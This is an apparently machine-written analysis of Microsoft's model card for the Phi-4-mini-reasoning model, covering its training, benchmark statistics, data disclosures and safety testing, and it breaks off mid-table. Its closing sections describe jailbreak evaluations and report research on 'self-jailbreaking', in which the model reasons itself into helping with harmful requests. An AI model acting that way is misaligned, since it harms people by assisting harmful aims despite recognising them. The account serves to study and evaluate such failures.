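# Microsoft's Model Card for Phi-4-mini-reasoning

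## The model, its training and what the card says about both

Phi-4-mini-reasoning is a small language model for solving mathematics problems step by step. It has 3.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Microsoft built it from Phi-4-Mini, a general-purpose model of the same size that the company had published earlier in 2025. At the end of April that year, Microsoft released Phi-4-mini-reasoning with open weights, so anyone can download its parameters and run the model on their own machine.

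The main public account of Phi-4-mini-reasoning is its model card, a document in which a developer describes an AI model's uses, training, test results, limitations and risks. Microsoft keeps this one (the mini card, for short) on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The card starts with a short summary, intended uses, release notes and a table of test scores, followed by instructions for running the model and a description of its training and data. The next section covers safety post-training, which is training after the main phase that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful content. It also mentions tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The section's heading includes the term red-teaming, which means tests in which people or programs deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour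 out of a model. Most of the rest is a long list of risks and advice to developers. The card ends with the licence, a trademark notice, an appendix on the benchmarks and a link to a separate data summary.

The card gives the release date only as "April 2025". A later data summary from Microsoft (2025) gives 29 April, while the model's technical report is dated 30 April. Two larger models with 14 billion parameters each, Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, came out at the same time; the data summary for Phi-4-reasoning from Microsoft (2025) gives 30 April. On 1 May, GitHub (2025) announced that developers could try Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-mini-reasoning in its model catalogue. Microsoft also hosts Phi-4-mini-reasoning on Azure, its cloud service. The model is available under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell it freely. Its context length, the amount of text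 it can handle at once, is 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### The four training stages

The technical report, *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), is about how to get a small model to reason well with a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown that it helps to train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. But DeepSeek had not published its detailed recipe, and researchers disagreed about how much data was needed.

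Two research groups had reported good results from LIMO and S1K, sets of about a thousand or fewer carefully chosen examples. Xu and colleagues trained Phi-4-Mini on each set, and both made the model worse. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, its score fell from 71.8% to 57.8% with LIMO and to 47.0% with S1K. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, it fell from 10.0% to 6.7% and 3.0%. The researchers concluded that a small model must be trained on a large volume of reasoning before a small, select dataset can help it. This is plausible, but the two runs establish only that these datasets fail when applied directly to this model, not that its size is the cause.

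The researchers built a large dataset by pooling eight public collections of mathematics problems with some of Microsoft's own. Three of the public collections, with about 350,000 problems in total, already included worked reasoning, which the researchers used unchanged. From the others they kept only the questions and had DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, write about eight rollouts (complete sampled answers, each with its chain of thought) for each question. This produced about 10 million rollouts for 1.6 million problems in all. A program then checked the answers. Such programs sometimes reject correct answers to complex problems, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rechecked the rejected ones.

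In the first training stage, which the researchers call mid-training, Phi-4-Mini learned to predict the correct rollouts token by token. The researchers used the same method as in ordinary pre-training, packing several short examples into each 16,000-token sequence to save computing time. They recommend adding data at this stage until the score on a validation set stops rising.

The next stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trained the model to reproduce example answers, using a smaller subset that spans many fields of mathematics and goes beyond college level. In this stage, each training sequence contained only one example, so that the model also learned where to end an answer.

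Both of these stages discard the incorrect rollouts. The third stage uses them. The researchers took questions of high-school level and above, paired correct rollouts with incorrect ones for the same question, and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Training minimises this quantity:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

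Here $x$ is the problem, $y_w$ the correct rollout and $y_l$ the incorrect one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a rollout, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before DPO began. Each fraction measures how far training has moved the model towards or away from a rollout. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly a shift counts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. At the start, both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model then doubles the probability of the correct rollout and halves that of the incorrect one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

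DPO uses a fixed set of answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model instead wrote new answers during training and received a reward of +1 if the final answer was right and −1 if it was not. The reward depended only on the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reached the right answer received the same reward as sound reasoning.

Xu and colleagues started from a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each of them scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. This caused trouble with such a small model. On hard problems the researchers had to sample as many as 128 answers to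 get a single correct one, and correct answers to the same problem ranged from about 12,000 to 20,000 tokens, which made training unstable.

They responded by keeping only prompts whose answers came out at fairly similar lengths. For hard problems, they sampled extra answers, then kept all the correct ones and an equal number of wrong ones. They dropped problems the model already solved more than about half the time. They also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 1.0 to 0.6 over the first half of training. The model's AIME score rose during training with these changes, whereas it fell with DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO.

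The researchers tested the model after each stage. GPQA Diamond, the last column, is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini, before any of this training | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Mid-training | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (the released model) | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

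The first two stages, both distillation, account for 33.3 of the 47.5 points the model gained on AIME. The effects of the later stages are harder to judge. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 6.7 points from DPO amount to two more problems solved, although the researchers averaged three runs. Each stage also builds on the one before, so the table doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without DPO.

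No sequence in these four stages was longer than 25,000 tokens, so the reasoning training did not use most of the 128,000-token context listed in the card. The model shares that context length with Phi-4-Mini.

### Where the card departs from the technical report

The mini card omits the reinforcement learning stage. It mentions reinforcement learning only from human feedback, as part of the safety training of the Phi-4 family in general. Its list of mathematical training data ends with the correct and incorrect answers used for DPO. The Azure catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-reasoning*, also omits the stage, and its description of the training ends with supervised fine-tuning and "preference modeling". Yet both report the model's scores after reinforcement learning. Someone who read only the card would attribute the 57.5% AIME score to distillation and preference training, but the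 model had scored 50.0% after those stages.

The earlier *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (March 2025) suggests how this came about. It describes a preview of the reasoning model that Microsoft was not yet ready to release. The preview was trained first on about 60 billion tokens of reasoning, then on about 200,000 selected examples, and finally with DPO on 300,000 preference samples, with no reinforcement learning. The training section of the mini card fits this preview better than it fits the released model, so Microsoft may have drafted the section for the preview and later updated only the scores. This is an inference from the two documents. In the card's instructions for running the model, Microsoft also twice mistakenly calls it "Phi-4-mini-instruct", the name of the released Phi-4-Mini, which again suggests reused text.

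The two technical reports also give different MATH-500 scores after DPO, 90.4 in the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* and 93.6 in the later report by Xu and colleagues. All other scores up to that point are identical, including the AIME and GPQA Diamond results after DPO. A newly trained DPO model would be unlikely to match the old one exactly on two of three tests, so a repeated measurement or a typing error seems more likely. The discrepancy changes how much each stage contributed on MATH-500. If the score was 93.6, DPO added 4.3 points and reinforcement learning 1.0, but if it was 90.4, they added 1.1 and 4.2.

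Microsoft writes in the card that the training set "consists exclusively of synthetic mathematical content" from DeepSeek-R1. But the first component it lists is a selection of publicly available questions together with part of the fine-tuning data for Phi-4-Mini. In the technical report, Xu and colleagues name AquaRAT, from 2017, and Ape210K, from 2020, among the sources. Both are years older than DeepSeek-R1, so it cannot have written their questions, and "exclusively" is roughly true only of the worked answers. Microsoft also writes that it kept only solutions verified as correct, but it lists incorrect answers as part of the preference data.

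In the card, Microsoft dates the training to February 2024, which is impossible because DeepSeek did not publish R1 until January 2025. The year is almost certainly a slip for 2025. The card lists February 2025 as the cutoff for public data, and Microsoft states in the later data summary that it first used the training data that month. Even the corrected date may not cover all the training, because the March preview lacked reinforcement learning and Microsoft may have added that stage in March or April.

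The card gives 150 billion tokens for the training data but about 30 billion for the mathematical content. The larger figure probably counts tokens processed, and the smaller one distinct tokens. Xu and colleagues report five epochs, or passes through the data, for the distillation stages, and five passes through 30 billion tokens make 150 billion. This is an inference, since neither document contains the calculation, and it is approximate because the later stages would add some tokens. The 60 billion tokens in the March report may be the same collection before the researchers removed the wrong answers, but the report's wording is unclear.

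Microsoft has left these errors in place. Unsloth, a company that redistributes open models in compressed form, hosts an earlier copy of Microsoft's card on its own page. Its text matches the July 2026 version, including "February 2024" and "exclusively". The visible differences are two links added since, one to a Hugging Face page for the technical report and one to the data summary. The copy is undated, so Microsoft could have made small edits in the first days after release.

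### The data summary of December 2025

The data summary, dated 10 December 2025, is a form with numbered questions and answers about training data. Microsoft uses the same form for three models: Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning. It gives all three the same release date, 29 April 2025, and the same description of the data, which repeats the card's sentence about exclusively synthetic mathematics. Neither can be right for Phi-4-mini-instruct. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, Microsoft trained that model on 5 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text and planned to release the reasoning model separately. Perhaps to accommodate all three models, the form gives the amount of training text as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens.

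Microsoft confirms that it used public datasets and synthetic data, that it cleaned the data, and that it is not collecting more to update the models. It does not name the public datasets, so the list in the technical report is far more informative. Asked whether it used personal data for training, Microsoft says that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", without answering yes or no. It responds the same way when asked about material under copyright, trademark or patent.

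The form resembles what two laws require. California's AB 2013, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces in *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation on their training data by 1 January 2026, three weeks after the date on the form. It covers systems released since the start of 2022 and lists twelve items. Many of these, such as aggregate consumer information, the cleaning of the data and the date of first use, also appear in Microsoft's questions. Developers must state whether their datasets include personal information or protected works, and Microsoft's answers leave both points open.

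The other law, the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary on 24 July 2025. The mini form has the template's three main parts but lacks its sections on scraped web data and user data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so Microsoft faced no immediate deadline.

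The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has not graded the mini model's form, but its *Phi-4* (2026) gives Microsoft's data summary for the larger general-purpose model Phi-4 a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. The evaluators found no document that Microsoft had explicitly published as its EU summary, so they assessed this form, whose structure closely matched the template. They singled out its answer on personal data as neither relevant nor clear. The mini model's form gives an identical answer. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that, of the five summaries the team reviewed, only the one for Phi failed.

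Microsoft names neither law in the mini form. Its later *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists an authorised representative and the date the model entered the EU market, both of which the mini form lacks. The December date and the choice of questions make it more likely that California's law prompted the form, but Microsoft has not confirmed that it filed the form under either law.

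## Intended uses, test results and stated limitations

Microsoft intends Phi-4-mini-reasoning for machines with little memory or computing power and for settings where answers must come quickly. The uses listed in the model card include formal proof generation, symbolic computation (work with formulas rather than plain numbers) and advanced word problems. In the release notes, Microsoft more tentatively calls the model "potentially suitable" for educational applications, tutoring built into other software, and phones or other small devices.

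Microsoft also states in the card that the model "is designed and tested for math reasoning only". It asks developers to check accuracy, safety and fairness before they use the model in a particular application, especially a high-risk one. Microsoft adds that nothing in the card changes the MIT licence, so the request is advice rather than a legal condition.

### What the tests measure

Microsoft's evidence for these uses is a table comparing the percentage of correct answers the model and seven others gave on three benchmarks. The two most useful comparisons are with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ("the 7B model"), a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024.

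| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 | 91.4 | 49.5 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning beats the 7B model on all three tests and o1-mini on one. Xu and colleagues ran the 7B model themselves but took o1-mini's scores from published reports, so o1-mini may have been tested with different prompts and settings.

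All three benchmarks score only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, and on MATH-500 a program compares the model's last expression with a reference answer. The results give reasonable support for using the model for word problems and symbolic computation, since AIME and MATH-500 include many problems of both kinds, although Microsoft reports no separate score for either.

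The test results give almost no evidence of how well the model writes formal proofs. A formal proof is an argument in a language that a program such as Lean can check line by line, and it has no final answer to compare. The natural test is to ask the model for such proofs and count how many the checker accepts, but Microsoft reports no such test. A high AIME score is weak evidence of this ability because a model can reach the right number through a faulty argument.

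Tutoring requires other skills, such as finding the mistake in a student's work or explaining a step at the right level. The benchmarks pose one question at a time and don't involve a student. Microsoft also warns in the card that Phi-4 models can become repetitive or inconsistent in very long chats, and a tutoring session might run that long. In July 2025, Microsoft Azure's *Reasoning reimagined* recommended a faster successor, Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, for interactive tutoring and mobile study aids. The evidence was again final-answer benchmarks, along with speed measurements on a data-centre GPU.

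The argument for running the model on phones is based on its size. Its 3.8 billion parameters take up 7.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, and would take up about 1.9 gigabytes if compressed to four bits each. But the card has no scores for a compressed version and no measurements of speed or memory use on a phone. Microsoft lists tests only on the Nvidia A100 and H100, which are both data-centre chips.

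In the card's appendix and its Azure catalogue entry, Microsoft wrongly describes GPQA Diamond as a test of "a wide range of mathematical questions". *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) states that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. So one of the three results lies partly outside the "math reasoning only" scope, and a reader who trusts the appendix would mistake the model's 52% for a mathematics score. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%, roughly what Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the weakest model in the card's table, scored.

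Users who copy the card's sample code will not reproduce the test conditions exactly, because the code sets the sampling temperature at 0.8, while Xu and colleagues tested at 0.6. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) report that temperature can matter a good deal on small benchmarks. When they varied it from 0 to 1 for nine models, accuracy shifted by up to 15 points.

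### How firm the lead over the 7B model is

Xu and colleagues say the model is better than open models nearly twice its size. On AIME 2024, it leads the 7B model by 4.2 points, or a little more than one of the 30 problems.

The standard error shows how far a score is likely to stray by chance. For a single run with a share $p$ of $n$ problems correct, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.575 \times 0.425}{30}} \approx 0.09,$$

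or 9 points. If the three runs that Xu and colleagues averaged were as informative as 90 different problems, the error would fall to about 5 points. But the runs repeat the same 30 problems, so as a measure of skill at problems of this kind the score has an error somewhere between 5 and 9 points.

Even if only the variation between runs matters for the comparison, because both models faced the same problems, that variation is large. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the 7B model ten times on AIME 2024 and got a mean of 52.3% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If Phi-4-mini-reasoning varies as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 5 points. Two equally good models would then differ by 4.2 points or more in about 40% of such comparisons.

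Repeated runs of another model show the same thing directly. The first 28 runs listed in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) range from 60.0% to 80.0% on AIME 2024. Averaging the first 27 in consecutive groups of three gives scores from 64.4% to 74.4%, a spread of 10 points.

Abdin and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who built the larger Phi-4-reasoning models, warn that two averages of five runs each can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025, which makes side-by-side comparisons unreliable. One DeepSeek model's scores ranged from 30% to 70% across 50 single runs. The Microsoft researchers therefore averaged 50 runs for their own AIME 2025 scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten. Microsoft released the mini card at about the same time as Abdin and colleagues' warning, and the card reports three-run averages without error margins.

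The 57.5% score can't come from three runs of 30 problems, because 57.5% of 90 answers is 51.75. The nearest possible scores are 56.7% and 57.8%. Four runs would fit, since 69 correct answers out of 120 is exactly 57.5%. The 3.0% that Xu and colleagues report for Phi-4-Mini after training on the S1K dataset is also impossible with three runs, and is perhaps a slip for 3.3%. Their other eight AIME scores all equal a whole number of problems out of 30, but only about a third of three-run averages should. The AIME scores may therefore come from a different number of runs than the three they report.

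The MATH-500 lead looks more reliable. With 500 problems, the standard error of a single run is about 1 point for each model, and the 3.2-point lead is twice the standard error of the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, a larger test does not remove differences in how people run it, and several other groups measured higher MATH-500 scores for the 7B model than Microsoft did. DeepSeek's own figures appear in a copy of its model card on Hugging Face, and Open R1, an open project to reproduce R1, gives others in its model card for *OpenR1-Distill-7B*.

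In July 2025, Microsoft researchers retested both models for *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), the paper that introduced Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning. They averaged the scores from 64 runs on AIME and eight on the other two tests. Microsoft Azure called this method "more accurate".

| Model and source of the measurement | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
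|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, Microsoft, April 2025 | 53.3 | 91.4 | 49.5 |
| 7B model, DeepSeek | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 7B model, Hochlehnert and colleagues | 52.3 | 94.1 | – |
| 7B model, Open R1 | 51.3 | 93.5 | 52.4 |
| 7B model, Microsoft, July 2025 | 53.7 | 93.0 | 47.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Microsoft, April 2025 | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Microsoft, July 2025 | 48.1 | 91.2 | 44.5 |

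In the retest, the 7B model is ahead on all three benchmarks. Averaging over 64 runs reduces the random variation in each AIME score to less than a point, so Phi-4-mini-reasoning's 5.6-point deficit on AIME is much harder to dismiss as chance than its original 4.2-point lead. The researchers had a motive to show that their new model improved on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, but none to favour DeepSeek's model, which also beat their own on every test.

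Phi-4-mini-reasoning's AIME score fell 9.4 points between April and July, while the 7B model's score barely changed. Luck in the first runs could explain part of the drop, but the scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond also fell, so a difference in settings or in the choice of model version probably contributed. Abdin and colleagues, for example, chose the final version of their larger model by its AIME 2024 score, which tends to favour versions that happened to do well. Xu and colleagues do not describe how they chose theirs, and the July paper does not discuss the drop.

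Leaked test problems may also have inflated the scores. Microsoft describes removing benchmark problems from the training data of Phi-4-mini-instruct, but neither the model card nor the technical report for Phi-4-mini-reasoning mentions doing this. The July researchers also ran AIME 2025, which is too recent to be in most of the public datasets. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 31.8% and the 7B model 35.9%. Both scores fell by similar amounts from 2024, and Abdin and colleagues found that most models do worse on the 2025 exam. This gives no sign that Phi-4-mini-reasoning benefited more from leaked problems than the 7B model did.

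The retest supports a more modest version of Microsoft's claim. Phi-4-mini-reasoning beat two other 7-billion-parameter models, Bespoke-Stratos-7B and OpenThinker-7B, on every benchmark, and beat DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model by about 4 points on each of the two mathematics tests. It is strong for its size, but the best evidence puts it slightly behind the 7B model it supposedly surpassed. Microsoft's card still shows only the April scores.

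### The stated limitations

Below the test results, Microsoft lists eight limitations. The first two concern language. The Phi models work less well outside standard American English, and Microsoft says developers should test for gaps in performance and safety in their own language. The third is stereotypes or unequal representation of groups, and the fourth is offensive content. The fifth is false information in general, and the sixth is false information about elections. The last two are weak coverage of programming outside common Python packages and poor answers in very long conversations.

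Seven of the eight limitations appear word for word in *Phi-4-mini-instruct*, Microsoft's card for the general-purpose model in the same family. The exception is the election warning, which is also the only limitation in the Phi-4-mini-reasoning card that Microsoft presents as a test finding. It says the model has an "elevated defect rate when responding to election-critical queries". A defect rate is usually the share of test responses that contain harmful content, though here it seems to include incorrect information too. Microsoft gives no rate, comparison or description of the test, so "elevated" could mean 3% or 40%. The origin of the warning is also unclear, because testers did ask Phi-4-mini-instruct about elections, but Microsoft reports no particular weakness there.

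Some of the shared text does not fit a mathematics model. Microsoft warns that most "Phi 4 training data is based in Python". For Phi-4-Mini, this can only be true of the code in its training data, and the data added for Phi-4-mini-reasoning was mathematics. Microsoft's advice to check code that uses less common packages is still sensible, but it does not show how well this model programs after its extra training.

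The claim about languages is more misleading. Under the benchmark table, Microsoft writes that the model "achieves a similar level of multilingual language understanding and reasoning ability" to much larger models. The table contains no multilingual test, and the card lists English as the only supported language. The same sentence makes more sense in the Phi-4-mini-instruct card, because that card lists 23 languages and includes two multilingual benchmarks. One of them, MGSM, consists of school mathematics problems in several languages. It would have suited Phi-4-mini-reasoning well, but Microsoft reports no MGSM score for that model.

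Microsoft also calls the Phi-4 family "general purpose models" in a card that restricts this member to mathematics. The phrase introduces five areas in which it asks developers to take responsibility:

- **Allocation:** decisions that affect people's legal status or access to things such as housing, jobs and credit, which call for further assessment and work to reduce bias.
- **High-risk uses:** situations where a wrong or unfair answer could do serious harm, such as legal or health advice.
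- **Misinformation:** developers should tell users that they are dealing with an AI system and can connect the model to reliable documents.
- **Harmful content:** developers should check outputs and use safety classifiers, programs that detect harmful text.
- **Misuse:** fraud, spam and malware.

All five are identical in the Phi-4-mini-instruct card. None mentions education, although the release notes suggest it as a use. Allocation comes closest, because a program that marks examinations can affect a student's prospects, but developers would have to make that connection themselves. Microsoft Azure later proposed the successor model for automated assessment.

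There is a good argument for the shared text. People can use open weights for any purpose, and a model trained from a general-purpose one will still answer questions about health, politics or the law. If Microsoft warned only about mathematics, those users would have less guidance. Some limitations also come from the model's size. Microsoft writes in both cards that a model of 3.8 billion parameters cannot store much factual knowledge and suggests pairing it with a search engine. Mathematical training is unlikely to remove this weakness.

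Other properties are less certain to carry over, because further training can damage or improve abilities that it does not target. The LIMO experiment that lowered Phi-4-Mini's mathematics scores also cut its GPQA Diamond score from 36.9% to 24.8%, about the level of guessing. Abdin and colleagues found that one of their larger reasoning models scored 22 points higher than the model they started from on a standard test of following instructions. Microsoft published no such general tests for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, so a reader cannot tell which of the seven shared limitations still hold, or whether the extra training made any of them worse.

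The list also lacks warnings about mathematics itself. Microsoft does not mention that a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, which matters for proofs and tutoring. Nor does it mention that long answers tend to be less reliable. Hochlehnert and colleagues found this pattern in reasoning models across six mathematics benchmarks, most clearly above 10,000 tokens, and it held even for answers that were not cut off by the token limit. Phi-4-mini-reasoning often writes at that length on hard problems, so Microsoft could have suggested answer length as a simple warning sign for developers to test. Microsoft could also keep every warning it does include and remove much of the doubt by naming the model it tested beside each one.

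## Safety training and safety testing

Under the heading "Safety Evaluation and Red-Teaming" in the model card, Microsoft writes that the Phi-4 family "has adopted a robust safety post-training approach". The approach combines SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Microsoft used public datasets and some of its own, covering helpfulness, harmlessness and several categories of harm.

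All of this concerns the family. Microsoft does not mention any safety training for Phi-4-mini-reasoning itself, and Xu and colleagues describe none in the technical report. The paragraph does not quite match even Phi-4-Mini, because it mentions only English-language datasets, whereas the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* says Microsoft machine-translated its safety data into the model's other main languages.

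Microsoft writes that it developed Phi-4-mini-reasoning according to its responsible AI principles and assessed it with the risk and safety evaluation tools in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The assessment focused on harmful content, direct jailbreaks and "model groundedness". Microsoft gives no scores, thresholds or sample sizes. The closest thing to a result is a warning about elections, also without numbers, in the list of limitations.

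The paragraph ends by referring readers to the card itself, the "Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning Model Card", for more on safety. The technical report uses the same paragraph, word for word, as its safety statement. The reference makes sense there, but readers who follow it find the same text again, with only the paragraph on the Phi-4 family and the general list of risks added.

Despite the heading, Microsoft describes no red-teaming of this model. Some people count automated tests like Azure's as red-teaming, but Microsoft says in its transparency note on the tools that it did not design them to replace manual red-teaming.

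### How the Azure evaluation works

According to the transparency note, the Azure tools use a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate a hostile user trying to draw harmful replies from the model under test. A second GPT-4o model then labels each reply and generates a reason for the label. For harmful content, the labels cover hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm.

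In its guide to the evaluators, Microsoft sets out a severity scale from 0 to 7. By default, a reply passes if it scores 3 or less. The defect rate is the share of replies that score above the threshold:

$$\text{defect rate} = \frac{\text{number of replies with } s_i > t}{n}$$

Here $s_i$ is the severity score of reply $i$, $t$ is the threshold and $n$ is the number of replies. Raising $t$ from 3 to 5 would limit the count to the most severe replies, so the same test could produce a much lower rate. Because developers can change $t$, a defect rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

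Sample size also matters. If a tester finds no harmful replies among $n$ independent ones, the true rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at the 95% confidence level, which is about 26% for ten replies and 3% for a hundred. The sample code in Microsoft's guide generates at most ten conversations, though Microsoft presumably used more for its own models.

A direct jailbreak is one that the user puts in their own message. To separate its effect from the model's ordinary weaknesses, a developer runs the same simulated conversations twice, once unchanged and once with a jailbreak added to the first message. A reply counts as a jailbreak defect if it is harmful in the second run and was harmless or less harmful in the first.

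Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* defines groundedness as how well a response matches a source text supplied with the question, without invented additions. A language model scores it from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more passes by default. If the source text says Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, an answer of Paris is ungrounded. The test does not check whether a proof is sound. Most mathematics problems come without a source text, so the test is mainly relevant when a developer connects the model to a search engine, as the card suggests.

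In the transparency note, Microsoft says that the tools work best in English and that the hate category does not cover disability, sexuality or religion. When Microsoft compared the automatic labels with human ones on 500 English texts per category, agreement was high for sexual content and self-harm but lower for violence and hate. Microsoft therefore asks developers to have people review the results.

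The four categories also miss some harmful responses. A model could give instructions for fraud or theft that contain no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, and still have a low defect rate. Microsoft lists fraud and malware as possible misuses in the card, but the assessment it describes may not have covered either.

### Microsoft's results for Phi-4-Mini

Microsoft has published results from this kind of evaluation for Phi-4-Mini. **It ran the evaluation before the mathematics training, so the results do not cover Phi-4-mini-reasoning.** The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* gives the following defect rates for Phi-4-Mini and Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model of similar size.

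| Harmful content | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-Mini with known jailbreaks | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B with known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 6% | 2% | 8% | 11% |
| Sexual content | 6% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Self-harm | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Hate | 3% | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| Average | 3.75% | 1.25% | 5% | 8% |

Surprisingly, Phi-4-Mini gave fewer harmful replies when the prompts contained jailbreaks. The Microsoft researchers suggest that the model detects jailbreaks and then becomes less likely to comply. This is plausible, but they tested known jailbreaks, and the model's safety training may have included similar ones, so the rate of harmful replies may not stay as low with new jailbreaks.

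The researchers also used XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether a model answers harmful prompts and whether it refuses harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a running Python program. Phi-4-Mini refused 93.5% of the harmful prompts and 20.8% of the harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B refused about as many of the harmful prompts (92.5%) but fewer of the harmless ones (15.6%).

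An independent human red team at Microsoft also examined Phi-4-Mini repeatedly during post-training, and the developers created new training data in response to the team's findings.

### Does safety training survive reasoning training?

Phi-4-mini-reasoning started with this safety work already done, but then went through four stages of mathematics training, none of which directly rewarded refusals. DPO and GRPO both discourage a model from moving too far from a reference model, but that reference was probably copied after distillation had changed the model.

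The reused Phi-4-Mini data, or the in-house datasets that Xu and colleagues do not describe, may have contained some safety examples. However, the researchers sorted their data by mathematical field and difficulty, which suggests it contained few refusals, if any.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) independently tested nine reasoning models, including Phi-4-mini-reasoning, and the models they were trained from. The researchers used the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without adding any jailbreaks. GPT-5 graded each final answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (detailed, usable help), and the researchers counted every score above 1 as harmful. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while each reasoning model did so for 60% to 95%.

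This is the best available evidence on the model's safety, and it suggests that the model lost most of Phi-4-Mini's tendency to refuse. Both versions received the same requests and were scored by the same grader, so the increase can't be due to a difference between StrongREJECT and Microsoft's own tests.

The exact rates are less certain. A score of 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail, so the figures include weak answers as well as dangerous ones. Yong and Bach fixed the length of the chain of thought at 500 tokens, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning often writes many thousands on hard mathematics problems. The model might refuse more or less often with a longer limit.

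Yong and Bach found a pattern in the chains of thought that they call self-jailbreaking. The model writes that a request is harmful, then assumes an innocent purpose that the user never mentioned, and helps. This happened in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, and the paper includes an example from Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The models could still recognise harm when asked to classify the same requests, labelling 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

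The researchers used another model, s1.1-7B, to test whether the self-jailbreaking sentences cause the harmful answers. From its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, they estimated its tendency to comply and the level of harm it assigned to the request. They then regenerated each self-jailbreaking sentence until it no longer contained the excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9, while the replacements left both almost unchanged. This is evidence that the sentences contribute to harmful answers in s1.1-7B, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment on Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

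### Evidence from other models

In 2023, before reasoning models became common, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it. Studies of reasoning models have since found large losses in safety. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba before and after reasoning training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matching versions that had not had reasoning training. Its safety test, HADES, is a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful responses.

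| Study | Models | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
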